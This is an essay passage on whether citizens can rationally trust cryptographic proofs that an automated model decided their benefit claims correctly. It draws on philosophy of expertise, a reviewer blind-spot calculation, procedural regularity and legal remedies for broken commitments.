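Mathematicians depend on one another too. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, argued that people come to believe a theorem by discussing its proof, simplifying it, using it and finding mistakes in it. They criticized the formalist view that a proof is a string of symbols that obeys rules, which they thought many supporters of program verification had adopted. Koenig (2014), in *Social Processes and the Design of Programming Languages*, recalls their observation that sizable groups of mathematicians come to understand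 and believe very few of the hundreds of thousands of theorems that appear each year. A long and tedious proof that a program is correct would attract even fewer readers. In the early version of their paper, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis therefore predicted that program verification was "bound to fail in its primary purpose".

The proof file for a benefit decision is an extreme case of what they had in mind. Nobody will read its megabytes of numbers for insight, and zero knowledge prevents readers from learning anything about the model beyond the statement being proved. If justified belief requires people to discuss each proof, the claimant is not justified in believing the proof of her decision.

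But people can discuss the system that produces the proofs. One published design may serve millions of decisions, and theorists, programmers and attackers can study it for years. This social process gives people grounds to trust the proof system, the constraints and the checker, and through them each proof file. Those grounds will be weaker where the system changes constantly or has complicated specifications, which De Millo and colleagues named among the obstacles to verifying real programs. If the department rewrites its constraints every few months to suit a new kind of model, reviewers will always be studying the previous version.

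The 1979 paper still divides computer scientists. In *A Polemical Overreach?*, Lipton (2019) reported that Harry Lewis of Harvard was including it in a collection of 46 classic papers, and that a colleague of Lewis's had accused it of polemical overreach. Its most pessimistic prediction has not held up, since researchers have verified whole operating systems, as Kroll and colleagues note. In *Social processes, program verification and all that*, Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan (2009) accepted that people develop proofs and programs socially, but argued that formal verification does not conflict with this and should make collaboration easier. A machine-checked soundness proof can do this for reviewers of the benefit system by sparing them thousands of routine steps, which leaves them more time to ask whether the formal statement is the right one.

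### Choosing whom to believe

John Hardwig argued in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) that relying on experts can be fully rational. If a layperson has good reason to think that an expert has good reason to believe something, then she has good reason to believe it too, even if she could never understand the expert's evidence. Refusing to defer would sometimes be irrational. Experts also depend on one another in this way. Hardwig's example was a physics experiment whose report had 99 authors, none of whom could have vouched for all of it alone.

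Hardwig's principle can justify a claimant's belief in a green tick only if some expert has the reasons for believing it. If a vendor keeps its proof system secret, no outside expert has examined it, and the claimant is relying on the vendor's own staff. She also needs some way to tell whether the experts she has heard of are worth believing.

Alvin Goldman took up that problem in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001). Suppose the department's cryptographer says the system is sound and a university researcher says it is broken. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a novice can use:

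- how well each expert answers the other's arguments;
- how many other experts agree with each;
- what people qualified to judge them say about their competence;
- what each stands to gain;
- how often each has been right before.

He warns that the number of experts on one side is weak evidence if most of them are repeating what one of them said. For example, ten endorsements that all cite the same audit provide roughly as much evidence as the audit alone.

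Past success is the most useful evidence on the list, because a novice can sometimes confirm it without understanding the method. Someone who can't follow an astronomer's calculation can still see the eclipse on the predicted day. Cryptographers can offer similar evidence when a system is broken. In the Swiss voting case, Lewis and colleagues published a false shuffle that the checker accepted, and anyone could see that a vote had changed.

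Nobody can show that a system is sound as simply as a forged proof would show that it is unsound. Its defenders can only point out that skilled people have tried to forge a proof and failed. In a dispute, a layperson should therefore ask the critic for a forgery and ask the defender who has tried to make one. A critic who can't produce a forgery may still be right, because some real weaknesses don't lead to one quickly.

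In her 2002 Reith Lectures on trust in public life, *A Question of Trust*, Onora O'Neill argued that more trust is a poor goal, since trusting the untrustworthy does harm. People need to place trust intelligently, which requires information they can assess and sources they can question. Guarantees do not remove the need for trust, because every chain of guarantees must end in something people trust without a further guarantee.

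By O'Neill's standard, the tick is useful if it helps the claimant tell an honest department from a dishonest one. A tick that she would see in both cases is harmful, even if it reassures her. It might well do so, judging by the survey in which most people approved of an invented certifying body. The charity could help by naming the reviewers beside the tick, saying what the proof doesn't cover, and giving the phone number of someone who will answer questions.

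### Five reviewers

The best case for relying on proofs combines these ideas. A proof lets the claimant depend on a scattered group of academics, charity programmers, rival companies and amateurs, instead of on the department alone, which has an interest in the answer. Any of them can expose a fault, and one person's working forgery outweighs the approval of all the rest. She doesn't need most of the group to be honest or competent, so long as one capable member looks in the right place and tells the public.

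Suppose five reviewers examine the constraints, and each has a 30 per cent chance of missing a certain fault. If their misses are independent, the chance that all five miss it is 0.3⁵, or 0.24 per cent. But reviewers learn from the same textbooks and use the same tools, so they may share blind spots. If there is a 5 per cent chance that the fault lies in a blind spot they all share, the chance that all five miss it rises to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.3⁵, or about 5.2 per cent, which is more than twenty times as high.

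| Reviewers | No shared blind spot | 1% chance of one | 5% chance of one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30.7% | 33.5% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 3.7% | 7.6% |
| 5 | 0.24% | 1.2% | 5.2% |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 1.0% | 5.0% |

If there is a 5 per cent chance that the reviewers share a blind spot, doubling their number from five to ten gains almost nothing. It would be better to spend the money on reviewers who use different methods. One could try to forge proofs, another could rewrite the constraints from scratch, and a third could attempt a machine-checked proof that the constraints are correct. If all five reviewers search with the same AI model, they will probably miss the same flaws more often.

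Nobody has measured these rates for real reviewers, so the figures illustrate the reasoning rather than estimate the risk. Several audits missed the Zcash flaw over four years, which shows that reviewers do share blind spots. The calculation also depends on five people actually reviewing the code. Publishing code doesn't ensure that anyone reviews it, and each potential reviewer may assume that others already have.

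Still, 5.2 per cent is the chance that all five reviewers miss a fault if there is one. If a system has a one in five chance of containing such a fault, the chance that it contains one they all miss is about 1 per cent. To profit from the fault, someone in the department would also have to find it and be willing to use it. This is a large improvement on taking the department's word.

### Would she have heard?

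The claimant will probably never meet a reviewer, so she has to rely on not having heard of any problems. The strength of that evidence depends on whether she would have heard about a problem if there were one.

Suppose a member of the public thinks there is a 20 per cent chance of a serious fault. If she lives where she would hear of such a fault 90 per cent of the time, hearing nothing should lower her estimate to about 2 per cent, since 0.2 × 0.1 ÷ (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8) = 0.024. If she would hear of it only 10 per cent of the time, hearing nothing should lower her estimate only to about 18 per cent, so she has learned almost nothing, even if the reviewers are excellent.

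So she needs to know that reviewers exist, that they can speak freely, and that people would listen. An ordinary citizen can find out a good deal about this. If reviewers sign their reports, she or a journalist can look up their employers and reputations. It is a good sign if they have criticised the government before and kept their jobs. A published history of faults that outsiders found and the department repaired is better evidence than a record with no reported faults, which may mean that nobody looked or that nobody dared to report what they found.

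The defence weakens quickly under a ruler who controls the universities, courts and newspapers. Suppose each of the five reviewers still has a 70 per cent chance of finding the fault, but one who finds it dares to report it only one time in five. Each reviewer then has a 14 per cent chance of reporting the fault, and the chance that nobody does is 0.86⁵, or 47 per cent. If three of the five work abroad and can report freely, that chance falls to about 2 per cent.

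Foreign reviewers can help because a university abroad can examine identical copies of the proof file and the published checker without the ruler's permission, which is rarely true of an ordinary audit. But the ruler can block the university's website, call its researchers enemies of the country, or refuse to publish the constraints. He can also control the auditors who confirmed which weights the commitment C stands for. Because the weights are secret, reviewers abroad then can't tell whether anyone independent examined the model, even if every proof about C is valid. The claimant would learn that the government used a model it had chosen and certified itself.

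Harack argues mainly for verification between companies and regulators and between states such as the US and China, where the parties can inspect the checking code "down to the byte". A state can employ cryptographers who answer to it alone, but a citizen facing her own government usually has none. Even for states, Harack warns against assuming that current secure chips would withstand a determined great power.

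### Rules that apply to everyone

Suppose the reviewers are independent and the proof is sound. The claimant now knows that the department treated her according to its declared procedure. Kroll and colleagues call this procedural regularity. It includes four assurances:

- the department used the same policy for each decision;
- it fixed the policy before it knew whom the decisions would concern;
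- anyone with the policy and the inputs could reproduce each decision;
- no interested party controlled the random choices, if there were any.

They connect it to an old principle of American law. In 1894 the Supreme Court held that a woman had received due process because general laws, not laws made to affect her individually, had determined her rights.

Kroll and colleagues' main example is the lottery in which the US State Department selects applicants for up to 50,000 permanent-residence visas a year. Some applicants suspect that officials favour certain people, and this may expose winners to reprisals from anyone who thinks they secretly worked with the American government. The lottery for the 2012 fiscal year at first reported incorrect results because of programming errors and lax management. Kroll and colleagues propose that the department publish commitments to its software and to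 all the applications, take random numbers from a public ceremony, and prove that the software turned these inputs into the announced results. Proving that officials added no invented applicants is harder, and the same problem arises in verifiable voting.

The losers in a lottery can ask for little more than procedural regularity, because only the draw decides which eligible applicants win. A benefit claim is different, because the claimant has a right to the money if she meets the conditions. Kroll and colleagues say that procedural regularity does not make a policy good or its reasoning sound. For example, a department could adopt a rule that refuses everyone from one town and prove that it had applied the rule without exception.

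### Reasons and signals

Jeremy Waldron argued in *Theoretical Foundations of Liberalism* (1987) that a social order should be justifiable to each person living under it, in terms that person can understand. On this view, a reliable signal is not enough, however small its error rate. If the department tells the claimant that it refused her because she has £20,000 in savings, she can reply that the money belongs to her mother. If it tells her only that the audited model refused her and the proof is valid, it gives her no reason she can dispute, and she can only accept the verdict or distrust the mathematics.

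One might answer that governments already use many methods the public doesn't understand. Courts convict people on DNA evidence, though few defendants could explain the chemistry. Kroll and colleagues write that American courts took years to accept DNA tests, and that in 1993 the Supreme Court told judges to consider whether scientists had tested, reviewed and published a method. The judges were also novices, and they looked for the kind of evidence Goldman recommends.

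The DNA example supports a limited role for proofs. When a DNA test places a defendant at the scene, he can reply that he was there the day before. The test supports only one step in the case against him, and he can follow and dispute the rest. Similarly, a proof can support the statement that the audited model handled the claim, while the department explains in words why it refused. This division seems to meet Waldron's demand, as long as the reasons given are the real ones. If the model's workings are too obscure for anyone to state those reasons, a proof that it ran correctly can't supply them.

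Proofs may also replace reasons that the public could otherwise have had. Bamberger and colleagues point out that redacting documents by hand is laborious, so officials may release more than they must. If proofs become easy to produce, officials may prove a few narrow facts and release nothing else. People who read full records sometimes discover things that nobody thought to ask about, but they cannot make such discoveries from a proof. Bamberger and colleagues therefore want decision-makers to consider, before adopting a proof, what the public gains from keeping the information secret and what chance discoveries it would lose.

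In the same article, Bamberger and colleagues see an advantage in how exact a formal statement has to be, because whoever writes one must make hard choices explicit. For tax audits, they suggest that a review board publish the criteria that any program for selecting taxpayers must meet. Each audit would then come with a proof that a certified program had selected the taxpayer. The program would stay secret so that tax cheats couldn't adapt to it, but citizens could argue about the criteria in ordinary language.

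Other proposals give the public less information to dispute. In *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes*, judges, police and companies publish commitments to their surveillance actions, prove that they acted consistently with those commitments, and release overall statistics. The designers can adjust how much each proof reveals. In *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws*, even the rules that govern access to people's encrypted data may be secret. Outsiders could confirm that officials followed the rules, and nobody could backdate a record. That is better than officials following no rule, but it is still the clearest case of a reliable signal without a reason, because people can't object to a law if they don't know what it says.

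### A broken promise and a remedy

Now suppose the department, which published its commitment and promised to prove any decision on request, produces no valid proof for the claimant's letter. Everyone can see that it broke its promise, but not why. Kroll and colleagues point out that when an agency can't or won't open a commitment, an observer can't tell whether it committed to nonsense, destroyed the key, or decided that the contents were too embarrassing to show. The claimant also doesn't learn whether she was entitled to the money, because even a decision from the wrong model may have been correct.

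A court can find out more by ordering the department to hand over the model and her file, then comparing both with the commitments. A commitment is most useful in a dispute at this point, because the department can't substitute a more presentable model unnoticed after the order arrives. The law can also set consequences for missing evidence. Kroll and colleagues cite a rule of American civil procedure under which a court may presume that lost electronic records were unfavourable to a party that destroyed them to keep them from its opponent. A benefits law could go further and treat every refusal without a valid proof as withdrawn, whatever the department's motive.

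Without such a law, knowing about the breach may do her little good. According to the summary of a talk on Kroll and colleagues' work, a person who suspects the process went wrong "has little recourse". A failed check gives her evidence, but she still needs a court that will hear her, an adviser, and enough money to live on until the judgment. Suppose the department can't prove 100 refusals. If one claimant in ten checks and half of those go to court, at most five get a new decision. All 100 get one if the law withdraws unproved refusals automatically and the charity checks every refusal.

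She also needs a remedy when the proof is valid. Bamberger and colleagues warn that commitments are "sticky", meaning that they bind an agency to its early mistakes as well as its good choices. For example, the committed model may misread an unusual pension and refuse everyone who has one, and every refusal will have a valid proof. Officials who notice the mistake must be free to overrule the model, and a tribunal must not treat the proof as an answer to the appeal. Kroll and colleagues also note that someone who examines only her own case can't detect discrimination between groups. They would let ordinary people check their own results while experts inside and outside government oversee the whole system.

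*Accountability in the Governance of Machine Learning*, the summary of another talk on publicly checkable records of automated decisions, argues that technology can support values such as fairness only when an organisation's practices support them too. A department that expects a judge to read its records has a strong motive to keep its promises, but a ruler who appoints the judges can openly break a commitment and carry on. The published record would still show what he had promised and where he had failed to prove it. A later government or a foreign court could use that record, though by then the claimant may have gone without the money for years.
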